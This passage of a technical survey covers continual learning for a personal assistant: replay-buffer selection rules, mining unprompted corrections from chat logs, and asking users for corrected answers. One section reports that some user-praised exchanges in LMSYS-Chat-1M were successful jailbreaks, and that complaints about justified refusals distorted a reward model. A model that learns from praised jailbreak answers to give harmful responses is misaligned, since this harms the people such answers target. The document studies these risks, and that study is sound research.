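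Kim and Kim tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on paper abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 shoppers, split by date into five periods. SPRInG's average ROUGE-1 score was 0.350 on abstracts and 0.326 on reviews, versus 0.337 and 0.312 for the best competing method on each task. SPRInG's texts also beat those of CAMA, a leading competing method, when judged by a model.

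The selection rule contributed only part of this. With the adapter alone and no retrieval, the scores were as follows:

| Interactions used for training | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 0.284 | 0.309 |
| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Highest-scoring 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |

Choosing by score helped on abstracts but made almost no difference on reviews. Retrieval then raised the abstract score from 0.324 to 0.351, a gain more than twice as large as the one from choosing by score instead of at random.

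The experiments on α cast more doubt on the rule. With α set to zero, which removes the second term, the score on abstracts was 0.324. With α set to infinity, which leaves only the second term and so removes the adapter's influence on the ranking, it was 0.323. Picking whatever was most plausible under the original model worked about as well as looking for changes in the user. Kim and Kim explain that the two terms usually rise and fall together in this data, which contains little garbled text. We therefore also can't tell from this data whether the second term protects against garbled text.

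The SPRInG score was also negatively correlated with plain surprise under the adapted model (−0.70 on abstracts and −0.34 on reviews), so it tends to favour less surprising examples, while Hazard and colleagues keep surprising ones. Both methods beat random selection in their own tests, but SPRInG chooses new material to learn, and Hazard and colleagues' method chooses old material to rehearse. Neither result justifies treating surprise as a general measure of an example's value.

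Kim and Kim tested a sudden change by replacing two periods of one researcher's abstracts with another's and then switching back. ROUGE-1 stayed within 0.007 of the score without the swap, and in the final period it was 0.346 with the swap and 0.349 without it. This test resembles someone else borrowing a user's phone for a while more than a user changing her mind about one thing.

The adapter takes up 12.33 megabytes at 32-bit precision, or about 6.2 megabytes at 16-bit, and the 50 stored items take up about 0.3 megabytes. These figures exclude the current period's interactions, which the system must hold until it can rank them. Those interactions are texts that people wrote themselves, so they already provide the training targets, as in Geyko and colleagues' tests. Doubling the store to 100 items brought no improvement.

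### Rehearsing old examples and retiring outdated ones

Once examples are in storage, the system has to decide how often to train on each. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) borrow from research on human memory. They give each example a memory strength m, which starts at 1 and decays with every training step:

m(t + 1) = m(t) × exp(−h), where h = (α + γφ(loss)) / S

α is the basic rate of decay, φ(loss) rises with the model's loss on the example (which is higher when the model gives the target answer a lower probability), and γ sets how much the loss matters. S is the example's stability. Training on an example resets m to 1 and usually raises S, so m then decays more slowly. The chance of replay is proportional to m^(−ζ), so a larger ζ concentrates replay on examples with low m.

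Suppose a hard example and an easy one both have a stability of 10, and the numerator is 0.5 for the hard one and 0.1 for the easy one. After 20 steps, their strengths are e^(−1) = 0.37 and e^(−0.2) = 0.82. With ζ = 1, the hard example is 2.2 times as likely to be replayed as the easy one. The paper also gives a different formula, in which the chance of replay is proportional to (1 − m)^β × e^(ρΔt), where Δt is the time since the last review. This gives an example no chance of replay immediately after a review.

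A second component spaces the replay sessions further apart each time, for instance at intervals of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15. On a sequence of three tasks, the complete method averaged 54.5% with the Qwen2.5-7B model, compared with 52.8% for replay at fixed intervals. It also led by 1.6 points with Mistral and 1.4 with Llama. In a sequence of 11 tasks, the largest gains came on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Training took 5% longer and used 6% more memory than with fixed-interval replay.

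Some of the supporting figures are unreliable. Lu and colleagues report average retention twice for the same four buffer sizes. Retention rises from 62.1% to 80.3% in one version and from 68.7% to 76.8% in the other. They also compare replay intervals twice, and in one version their own schedule has the most forgetting. The numbers in the forgetting column equal the gain in accuracy over fixed intervals, so the column heading is probably wrong.

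MSSR doesn't specify which exchanges should enter the buffer and has no way to remove one. That could cause problems when a user's circumstances change. As the model learns the tenant's new address, its loss on an exchange containing the old address rises. The estimated memory strength of that exchange then falls faster, so the system rehearses the old address more often.

CAMR has an explicit procedure for outdated material. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAMR*, train a small network to choose one of three actions for each arriving example:

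- ADD trains on the new example together with a random selection of old ones.
- MERGE also trains on the new example, but reserves some of the replay for related old ones. It leaves the texts separate.
- IGNORE skips the new example if it duplicates a stored one that the model already answers correctly. The model may still rehearse old examples.

The network's reward increases as the model's loss falls on the new example and on a few old ones left out of that update, and a small penalty for computation is subtracted. At most four old examples are added to training for each new one.

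Each fact has a subject, a relation and a scope. If two records give different values for the same subject, relation and scope, they conflict, and the program leaves the older record out of that update. It retires the older record permanently only if the new one explicitly replaces it, or if an authoritative update arrives for a fact that can have only one value. "The tenant's landlord" could be such a fact, but someone would first have to extract it from her messages. Without this structure, the program detects a conflict only if two requests are identical after minor clean-up of spacing and characters, so two differently worded letters to two landlords would both remain active.

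Yang and colleagues fed 100,000 facts to Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. Afterward, CAMR answered 92.94% of the original questions correctly, compared with 89.12% for random replay. In a separate comparison with equal replay limits, CAMR led by much less, 93.98% to 93.62% with four old examples per arrival and 96.70% to 96.62% with eight. The network never chose IGNORE for the 100,000 facts, because none was a duplicate. When the researchers added 2,361 exact copies to a stream of programming problems, it chose IGNORE for 957 of them.

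CAMR limits replay, but it would be hard to fit on a phone because it stores every distinct example and got its best results by training all of the model's weights. With a LoRA adapter, its score fell from 92.36% after 3,000 facts to 82.49% after 100,000, even though it replayed eight examples for each new one.

The method also assumes that new answers are correct. If the tenant confidently replaces a correct fact with a wrong one, and the system treats her as an authority, CAMR will retire the true record. Its retention tests exclude retired records, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake, although the program does archive those records. A more cautious version could treat an unconfirmed correction as a conflict, leaving the old record out of one update without retiring it.

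Wrong answers already in the buffer can also get extra training. *Reliable Replay Through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines rules that replay an example when an update would raise its loss. Suppose the tenant once mistyped a correction, and the stored target gives 03/04 as 4 March. Later training on her other dates makes this target less likely, which raises its loss. Such a rule would then replay the example and restore the mistake.

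Their remedy, SPHERE, averages each example's change in loss with the changes for similar examples. If the loss rises by 0.9 on the mistaken note and falls by 0.2 on each of three similar notes, the equally weighted average is a rise of 0.075, and the mistake gets little extra replay. The averaging can't help if she makes the same mistake in many similar notes, because their losses then rise together and the average stays high.

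On 15 text-classification tasks with a 300-slot buffer, the final scores were 0.661 for uniform replay, 0.689 for replay in proportion to loss, and 0.690 for SPHERE. With 3,000 slots, they were 0.641, 0.618 and 0.658, so replay by loss alone beat uniform replay only with the smaller buffer. Sun and colleagues added wrong labels only to images. On one image dataset with 60% of the labels wrong, SPHERE raised accuracy from 5.1% to 8.0%. On another dataset, with clean labels, it lowered accuracy from 16.3% to 15.3%.

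### Compressing many exchanges into a few

A model can learn from one synthetic text what it would otherwise learn from several real ones, so a very small buffer might work better with synthetic texts than with real exchanges. In *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training*, Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) search for a few synthetic texts whose combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of the real data. They minimise 1 − cos(u, v), where u and v are the two gradients. The search adjusts the texts' embeddings in small steps and regularly replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token, so the result is readable text.

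Earlier versions of this technique for text needed labels to calculate the gradients. The new method, OLGA, groups the texts by clustering or by existing records such as a topic field. For each group, it finds the 100 tokens whose average next-token probability under the model is highest relative to their average over all the data. If the model gives "heating" an average probability of 0.02 after messages about housing and 0.005 overall, the ratio is 4. OLGA rescales the probabilities of these 100 tokens to add up to 1 and uses them as the group's training target.

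On a stream, the program compresses each batch of 50 texts into five, then merges those with the five already in memory to produce a new five. If old and new texts have gradients of similar size, each merge halves the influence of older texts. After five merges, a batch retains about 3% of its original influence. The memory therefore adapts quickly but also loses old material quickly. Reservoir sampling, by contrast, gives every exchange the same chance of being kept. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues also tried weighting the old material by how much data it represented, but this lowered the score from 72.0 to 69.8.

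The tests of OLGA used five collections of film reviews and tweets and phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. When reducing 50 texts to five, OLGA beat the best selection of real texts by an average of 10.2 points. On streams, it beat k-center, the next best method, by 6.6 points. But OLGA is much slower than random selection. Reducing 1,000 texts to five took 10.7 minutes and gave an average accuracy of 80.9%. Drawing 50 texts at random first cut the time to 7.5 minutes and lowered accuracy to 80.0%. Two rounds of random selection took 5.5 seconds and reached 73.4%.

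The tests measured whether a model could recognise a sentiment or an emotion, which is very different from learning a correction. One synthetic text, which mixes phrases from several people's tweets, begins "I am feeling so much better after my recent health surgery yesterday". A similar mixture of the tenant's letters might still show that she writes about boilers and landlords, but it could easily lose the date she corrected. She also couldn't check a synthetic letter against real events.

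### Choosing among the rules

None of the methods in this section has results from people's conversations with an assistant. SPRInG comes closest, with results from dated texts by real individuals. The others have results only from labelled tasks and facts, although OLGA doesn't use the labels to build its memory. The three-score rule was at least tried on dialogue datasets.

For a small buffer on one person's phone, reservoir sampling with some slots for recent exchanges is a sensible starting point. It takes almost no computation, and the more elaborate rules have only narrow or uncertain advantages over random selection under comparable conditions. If the tenant's circumstances change often, removing old exchanges would probably help more than scoring new ones better.

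| Rule | Computation | Labels or corrected answers | Changing preferences | Odd or repeated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | One random number per exchange | Not needed for selection | Slow response unless the sample restarts | Keeps both in proportion to their frequency |
| Surprise, as in Hazard and colleagues | One model pass per example | Target answers and task boundaries | New material scores high, but old tasks keep their share of slots | Favours odd texts, including near-copies of them |
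| SPRInG, by Kim and Kim | Two model passes per example, then rescoring; slower answers when retrieval is active | The user's own texts or corrected answers | Adapts after each period | Should reject garbled text; no check for repeats |
| MSSR, by Lu and colleagues | About 5% more training time than fixed replay | Target answers | May rehearse outdated examples more often | Replays hard or odd examples more often |
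| CAMR, by Yang and colleagues | Search, extra tests and a learned policy; stores every distinct example | Trusted answers, with details of what they replace | Retires records after an explicit replacement | Can skip exact copies; a false correction may retire a true record |
| SPHERE, by Sun and colleagues | Extra loss calculations and comparisons between stored examples | Target answers | No retirement of old examples | Discounts isolated errors, but not repeated ones |
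| OLGA, by Pakdamansavoji and colleagues | Minutes per batch of 1,000 | No labels, but needs groups | Old material fades quickly | Blends both into synthetic texts |

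## Corrections that users give without being asked

None of the rules above uses a user's next message as evidence about the answer before it. Conversation logs contain many unprompted corrections like the tenant's, mixed in with new requests. To learn from these corrections, a system has to find them, work out what they imply about the answer, and judge which ones would help other users.

### Five kinds of feedback

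Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, distinguish four kinds of complaint and one of praise. They labelled the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 models. The table shows the number of cases they found of each kind, with an invented example of how the tenant might have responded to the note dated March 4.

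| Kind | Invented reply | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Tell my landlord the engineer is coming on the third of April." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, it's 3 April, not March 4." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That date is wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Which day of the week is that?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Perfect, thank you." | 9 |

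A user's correction helps a model fix an answer more than a complaint alone does. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to hard technical questions and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, revise them. The model fixed 49% of the errors without feedback and 81% when a simulated user gave the solution. In a smaller sample, it fixed about 66% when the user only described the problem and 60% when the user only said the answer was wrong.

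Real users rephrase twice as often as they give a correction. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong, and one said, "I just reprompt it, it's easier". A rephrased request can still provide a preference pair if the second answer is better than the first, but somebody has to check that it is.

Requests for clarification are the hardest to interpret. The 2024 scheme counts them as mild complaints, because the user expected information that the answer lacked. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive, because it shows engagement. "Which day of the week is that?" could get either label, so training on the same log can push a model toward an answer under one scheme and away from it under the other.

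### How often users give it

After removing non-English and offensive conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had 223 left, and 77 of them contained feedback. They compared these conversations with a sample of 100 from Hancock and colleagues' 2019 chatbot. The older sample contained only 11 complaints despite 48 known errors, while the newer conversations had 41 complaints per 100. Users may complain more to a model that seems able to act on the complaint.

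Other estimates vary widely. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, Peng and colleagues classified 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neither. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of the 34 conversations from WildChat. The sample is small, but a gap this large suggests that they also defined feedback more broadly. The other 75 conversations don't show how common feedback is, because they came from conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found it.

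The studies do agree that praise is rare. Feedback dominates the later part of long conversations, as Jin and colleagues also found. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 109 of the 111 messages from the fifth user message on contained feedback.

### Finding it automatically

To search a large log, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the open model Mixtral-8x7B a definition of each kind of feedback and asked it to copy out every instance and name its kind. A program then discarded any passage that didn't appear in the user's messages. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model extracted 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 43%. It found about 58% of the 101 real cases, which is its recall. It assigned the right kind to only 38 passages, but never confused praise with a complaint.

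The definitions were essential. When the researchers asked the model only for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels.

They then ran the method on 334,319 conversations and extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback. If precision stayed at 43%, about 75,000 of these would match a human's labels. Some of the others are debatable. One user asked a model how it worked and then wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The method marked this as a request for clarification, while the human annotator saw a new question.

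Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples for GPT-4o-mini and tested it in two ways. In the easier test, each excerpt contained a request, an answer and the user's reply, and every reply was feedback. The detector found 74 of 107 cases and raised no false alarms, which gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 69%. In the harder test, it labelled every message in whole conversations. Precision fell to 61% and recall to 36%. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

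| | Detector found feedback | Detector found none |
|---|---|---|
| Humans found feedback | 66 | 118 |
| Humans found none | 42 | 48 |

The perfect precision in the easier test means little, because a program that flagged the last message of every excerpt without reading it would have scored 100% on both measures. Whole conversations also contain ordinary messages, and the detector can wrongly flag any of them.

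Suppose a detector catches 69% of messages with feedback and mistakenly flags 10% of ordinary messages. Peng and colleagues found feedback in 18% of follow-up messages, so 1,000 such messages would include 180 with feedback and 820 without. The detector would flag 124 messages with feedback and 82 ordinary ones, giving it a precision of 60%. If only 50 of the 1,000 messages contained feedback, its precision would be 27%.

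This calculation doesn't explain why recall also fell. That is probably because an excerpt has only one answer for the reply to refer to, while in a long conversation the detector has to match replies to many answers and requests. In the long conversations, humans found feedback in 184 of the 274 messages (67%), so messages flagged at random would have contained feedback more often than the ones the detector flagged. In another test on whole conversations, which separated complaints from praise, the detector found 58% of the complaints, but only 30% of the messages it flagged as complaints were complaints.

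In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell good chatbot replies from bad ones. Letting the classifier read the user's next message raised its accuracy from about 75% to 95% in conversations where crowdworkers explained what was wrong with each bad reply. In conversations from a public chatbot, where users were free to ignore bad replies, the next message raised F1 only from 65% to 71%, although the classifier had no training on that data.

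Peng and colleagues used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and told it to treat a message as neutral unless there was strong evidence otherwise. They checked 100 of the resulting examples and found little noise. A shared service gets enough complaints that it can miss some through this caution, but the tenant's phone gets few. If 17% of her 30 daily messages are complaints, she makes about five a day, and a detector with 36% recall would find about two.

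### Praise is not a safe filter

Training on praised answers, which seems an obvious way to avoid most of these difficulties, worked only slightly better than training on random chats in an experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. They fine-tuned three base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, on 8,448 praised answers. A human evaluator preferred the fine-tuned versions to the originals in 69% to 82% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest model beat its original 78% of the time after training on praised answers and 75% after training on random chats. Most of the benefit probably came from training on examples of an assistant's answers, whether or not users had praised them.

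Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues sampled two datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, taking from each 1,000 messages whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew complaints, and 1,000 at random. An automatic toxicity detector rated the messages that led to praise slightly more toxic than the others in both datasets. The researchers read the messages and found that users tended to praise the model when it didn't refuse an improper request.

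In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training), in which users praised harmful answers to encourage more of them. The praised requests met 18% of seven quality criteria on average, compared with 31% for random requests. In WildChat, praised requests met 33% and random ones 31%. This small difference came mainly from a high score for creativity, and the praised requests were less specific than average.

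A system that keeps every praised exchange will therefore store some successful jailbreaks as examples to imitate. The average difference in toxicity is small, so most praised exchanges are probably harmless, but praise can't replace a separate check of the request and the answer. Users may also thank the system for a failed attempt out of politeness, and Kongsilp instructs his feedback-reading model not to count such thanks as a clear verdict.

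Complaints about refusals push a model the same way. Peng and colleagues built a dataset of 186,000 examples to train a reward model, which scores other models' answers. They corrected the labels on about 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. Without those corrections, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a refusal to a sensitive request fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a normal request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so it had apparently learned to score refusals lower in general. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in Liu and colleagues' samples, but complaints about them could evidently still distort a model, since the mislabelled cases were only about 0.3% of Peng and colleagues' data.

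### Training on what the complaint says

A user's complaint shows that an answer failed, and often why. Liu and colleagues tested whether the reason helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. They gave it only the request in one condition, and added the original answer and the complaint in the other. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations per condition, and added a comparison with randomly chosen requests.

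| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: criticised, complaint hidden | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: criticised, complaint shown | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
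| WildChat: criticised, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: criticised, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four comparisons and made almost no difference in the other. On WildBench, where questions are harder and about five times as long, showing the complaint lowered the score every time, by between 4 and 20 points. Choosing requests at random also worked at least as well on WildBench as choosing those that had caused complaints.

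Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already explicit about what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. Their method does encourage guessing, because the new answer draws on the complaint but the model is trained to produce it from the original request. In the tenant's case, the model would learn to write a friendlier note before anyone had asked for one. Such a guess may well improve the answer to a short, vague question, but it is more likely to conflict with a detailed request.

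GPT-4 graded both tests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in 2026 that model judges undervalue fixes based on feedback, which might explain part of the drop on WildBench, but the same judge rewarded such fixes on MT-Bench.

Liu and colleagues also tried ignoring the content of users' feedback and training the models towards praised answers and away from criticised ones. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, but its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data.

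### From complaints to preference pairs

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, use complaints to build preference pairs. GPT-4 checks the messages in a conversation against nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. For each answer that caused dissatisfaction, the procedure is as follows:

1. The conversation up to that answer becomes the prompt.
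2. The criticised answer becomes the rejected half of the pair.
3. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for instance "concise and direct answers".
4. GPT-4 writes the preferred answer with that summary as an instruction, along with another instruction that the response should be safe.

Of 148,715 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, about 12.8% contained signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, though that figure appears to double-count conversations that contained both. Dissatisfaction alone appeared in 13,582 conversations (9.1%), and the procedure produced 20,281 pairs. GPT-4's labels for dissatisfaction agreed only moderately with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the experts agreed with one another about as well.

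In a second version, a smaller model writes both answers, one with the summary and one without. The smaller models often failed to follow the summary. In a sample of 500 pairs, only about half of their preferred answers fitted the user's wishes better than the rejected ones, compared with over 70% of GPT-4's. Shi and colleagues removed the failures from the smaller models' data, leaving between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs, depending on the model. They kept all of GPT-4's pairs, so up to 30% of those may have the wrong answer marked as better.

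Training on the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions. UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts for which GPT-4 both wrote and ranked the answers, brought the same model to 32.5%, so most of the gain didn't require users' complaints. With Qwen 2, UltraFeedback did slightly better than WildFeedback, 40.6% to 39.4%. When the smaller models wrote their own answers, WildFeedback led for all three models tested, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. But the two collections contain different prompts, so even this lead may not come entirely from the complaints.

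### Corrections for everyone and for one person

Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. In the five-way scheme, this counts as an error with a correction, the most informative kind of complaint, even though the recipe correctly answered the original request. If a shared model trains on the corrected version, it may start giving vegan recipes to people who only asked for pasta.

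Don-Yehiya and colleagues give this example in their 2026 paper, where they use a second model to filter out such cases. The model classifies feedback by whether it would improve the answer for another user with the same question. The filter keeps complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing crucial information, and removes those about taste or personal circumstances. The model classified 47.9% of the complaints as applying to everyone. A human reviewer checked 165 of its decisions and agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3%, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

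The reviewer's agreement is encouraging, but a yes-or-no label doesn't suit every correction. The tenant's remark about the date looks like a factual correction, so the filter could easily pass it. But the same correction would be wrong for the user in Chicago, so a shared model would have to learn it together with the user's country or some other clue to the date format.

Personal taste is also a problem when corrections come from many users. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 49.9% wanted expansive answers, 36.0% wanted concise ones, and the rest had no clear preference. If a model usually writes at length, the users who want concise answers will complain and the others will have no reason to, so the complaints will be that answers are too long, even though more users prefer long ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their data overrepresents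 dissatisfied users. They selected typical preferences for their test set by grouping similar requests and taking the most representative cases from each group, but they describe no such step for the training pairs.

Jin and colleagues train a shared model on personal corrections by including a persona, a short summary of the user's past conversations, with each request. The model can then learn to prefer a vegan recipe when the persona mentions a vegan diet, and an ordinary one otherwise. This requires an accurate, current persona for every user, but some of the users they studied gave little feedback from which to build one.

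On the tenant's own phone, the filter should instead favor her personal corrections, which only her own adapter is likely to learn. Complaints that apply to everyone are also useful, but the model's developer can fix those for all users at once. Some of her preferences may be temporary, though. If she asks for a vegan recipe because a friend is coming to dinner, training on that request would give her the wrong recipe the following week. The system could wait until she has made a similar correction on several occasions, but it would then learn her lasting preferences more slowly.

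## Asking users for corrected answers and for permission

An assistant that can't tell whether a correction will last could ask the tenant. Her answer could also turn a vague complaint into a usable training target. But each question takes some of her time, and if they come too often she will start to ignore them. The assistant can therefore ask only a limited number of questions, just as the buffer has a limited number of slots, and how useful they are depends on when it asks and what it asks for.

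### When to ask

Qin and colleagues describe two different times for asking users. In their introduction, users supply preferred answers for everything in the buffer. In their detailed procedure, the system asks about each exchange as soon as it is selected for the buffer and stores it after the user replies. With random replacement, asking at selection takes about 362 questions in the first round, while waiting until just before training takes at most 128.

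Asking on entry also concentrates the questions at the worst time. An empty buffer admits everything, so at 30 exchanges a day, the tenant would face a question after every answer for her first four days. The difference between the two timings shrinks in later rounds if the buffer keeps a random sample of the whole stream, because she has already answered for the older exchanges:

| Exchanges | Questions on entry | Questions just before training |
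|---|---|---|
| 1 to 800 | 362 | 128 |
| 801 to 1,600 | 89 | 64 |
| 1,601 to 2,400 | 52 | 43 |

Waiting means the tenant must judge old notes and answer 128 questions at once, which takes more than an hour at half a minute each.

Random selection allows a better plan because the choice doesn't depend on what an exchange contains. A system that trains after every 800 exchanges can draw 128 different numbers between 1 and 800 in advance and ask users about those exchanges as they happen. This takes 128 questions, all about fresh answers and none about exchanges that are later discarded. A rule that compares scores can't do the same, because which exchanges keep their slots depends on the scores of later ones.

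If the assistant asked at random, most of its questions would still be about answers the tenant was happy with. If it asked only when she seemed dissatisfied, more of them would be about failed answers. Suppose 17% of her replies are complaints, the share that Peng and colleagues found in WildChat, and a detector catches 69% of complaints and wrongly flags 10% of other replies. Over 800 replies, the assistant would ask 160 questions, and 94 of them would follow a real complaint. Of 128 random questions, only about 22 would.

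This trigger works only if the user reacts, though. If the tenant reads the note dated March 4 and puts her phone away, the detector gets no signal. It also misses errors that she doesn't notice, which is a serious gap for users who cannot check the result. Asking a few questions at random, in addition to the targeted ones, would catch some of the errors that users don't react to and give a fairer estimate of how often the assistant is wrong.

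### The chatbot that asked what it should have said

Hancock and colleagues introduced the trigger based on dissatisfaction in their 2019 "self-feeding chatbot", which made small talk with crowdworkers. For each turn, the chatbot ranked 127,712 replies from conversations between people and sent the best fit, rather than composing its own.

A separate network scored the person's satisfaction from 0 to 1, based on the chatbot's last message and the person's reply. To provide training data, crowdworkers rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3 to 5 as satisfied, discarded the 2s to separate the two groups more clearly, and trained the network on 1,000 of the remaining examples. The person's reply was essential, because a remark such as "What are you talking about?" is far more informative about satisfaction than the chatbot's own message.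 The network clearly outperformed a method based on the chatbot's uncertainty about its own replies.

If the score was above a threshold of 0.5, the system saved the person's reply as an example of what to say at that point in a conversation, and the chat went on. If it was lower, the chatbot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" The system stored the answer with the conversation that preceded the bad message. The chatbot then cleared its history and invited the person to start a new topic. Raising the threshold makes the chatbot ask for corrections more often.

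In a sample of 200 answers, 53% could have served as replies without any changes, and 24.5% introduced a reply with a phrase like "you could say". Another 14.5% were instructions, such as "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is", and 8% offered several options. The researchers used this feedback without editing it. They trained the chatbot to predict it as an additional task, with a special token to distinguish it from ordinary conversation. Both tasks used the same weights, so learning to predict feedback could also improve the chatbot's replies.

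The test was to pick the right reply from 20 candidates. The table shows the accuracy of chatbots that started with a small or a large set of examples from conversations between people:

| Added training data | 20,000 starting examples | 131,438 starting examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 replies from satisfied people | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 answers to the question | 37.8% | 45.8% |
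| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

Corrected answers were more valuable than replies from satisfied users. With the small starting set, 20,000 corrected answers raised accuracy to 35.0%, almost as much as 60,000 of those replies did. The total gain fell from 9.4 points to 1.6 when the chatbot started with more examples. A modern assistant has had far more training than either version, so asking would probably not improve its general conversational ability, but asking is still its only way to learn how the tenant writes dates.

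Only part of the method suits an assistant. The chatbot can imitate the person in small talk because both sides do the same thing. The tenant's requests are poor examples of what her assistant should say, but her answers to its questions are still useful. Hancock and colleagues point out that such answers remain useful in any conversation where the two sides have different roles.

Their fixed question would also irritate someone who had just written, "No, it's 3 April." The assistant could instead revise the note and ask her only to confirm the new version. It could ask the open question only after complaints such as "That date is wrong", which don't give the right answer.

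### Ratings, comments and rewritten answers

Tapping a thumbs-down button takes a second or two, while writing a better answer may take a minute. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2023) compared how useful these kinds of feedback are for training. More than 700 crowdworkers in the United States carried out tasks, such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau, with chatbots that could search the web.

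After each answer, the worker rated it good or bad. If it was bad, the worker explained why and chose where the fault lay: in the search query, in the use of the search results, or elsewhere. The worker then supplied a better query, marked the relevant passage or wrote a better answer. The researchers trained two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of this feedback. Crowdworkers then talked to the new versions and judged the following shares of their answers to be good:

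| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Ratings, used to pick the best of several answers | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Ratings, used with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Rewritten answers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the faulty step | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the faulty step and ratings, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

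DIRECTOR gives the model a second output, which estimates whether each possible next token belongs in a good answer. When generating text, the model combines this estimate with the token's ordinary probability.

Rewritten answers helped BlenderBot 2 more than ratings did, but ratings helped SeeKeR more. The first round of training data had ratings for 38,523 answers and rewrites of only 6,601 of them, so each rewrite probably taught the models more than each rating. The comparison is less favourable to rewrites per minute of the user's time. If a rewrite takes 30 seconds and a rating takes two, a user could rate 15 answers in the time it takes to rewrite one.

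Comments did comparatively badly partly because Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot to predict the comment, as Hancock and colleagues had done. Current models can use a comment to revise the answer. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, even a description of the problem without its solution helped a small model fix more errors. Comments are therefore probably more useful today than the table suggests, provided somebody checks the revisions.

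Corrections to the faulty step worked better than any other single kind of feedback. They make sense for any assistant that looks things up before it answers. If the tenant's assistant had taken the date from an email, it could ask whether it had opened the wrong email or misread the right one, which a rewritten note wouldn't show.

The feedback also remained useful for later models. A 175-billion-parameter chatbot trained partly on feedback about the smaller chatbots gave good answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for a model of the same size that had only a few examples in its prompt. The first also had other dialogue training, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the feedback. Still, a phone that stores its owner's corrections as text could reuse them when a better model replaces the old one.

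### Learning from edits

Suppose the assistant puts the note into an editable draft, and the tenant changes "March 4" to "3 April" before sending it. She would have had to fix the date anyway, so the correction takes no extra effort. The two versions form a preference pair that differs only in the date. If she changed two words in a 60-word note, the system can also focus training on those two and avoid learning the incidental choices in a full rewrite.

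The amount of editing can also serve as a rough rating, but a large edit doesn't always mean the draft was bad. The tenant might add a front door code that the assistant couldn't have known. Training on that edit would make the model more likely to invent door codes, so the system should first check whether the request contained the information needed for the change. She might also delete the whole draft because she has decided to phone her landlord instead.

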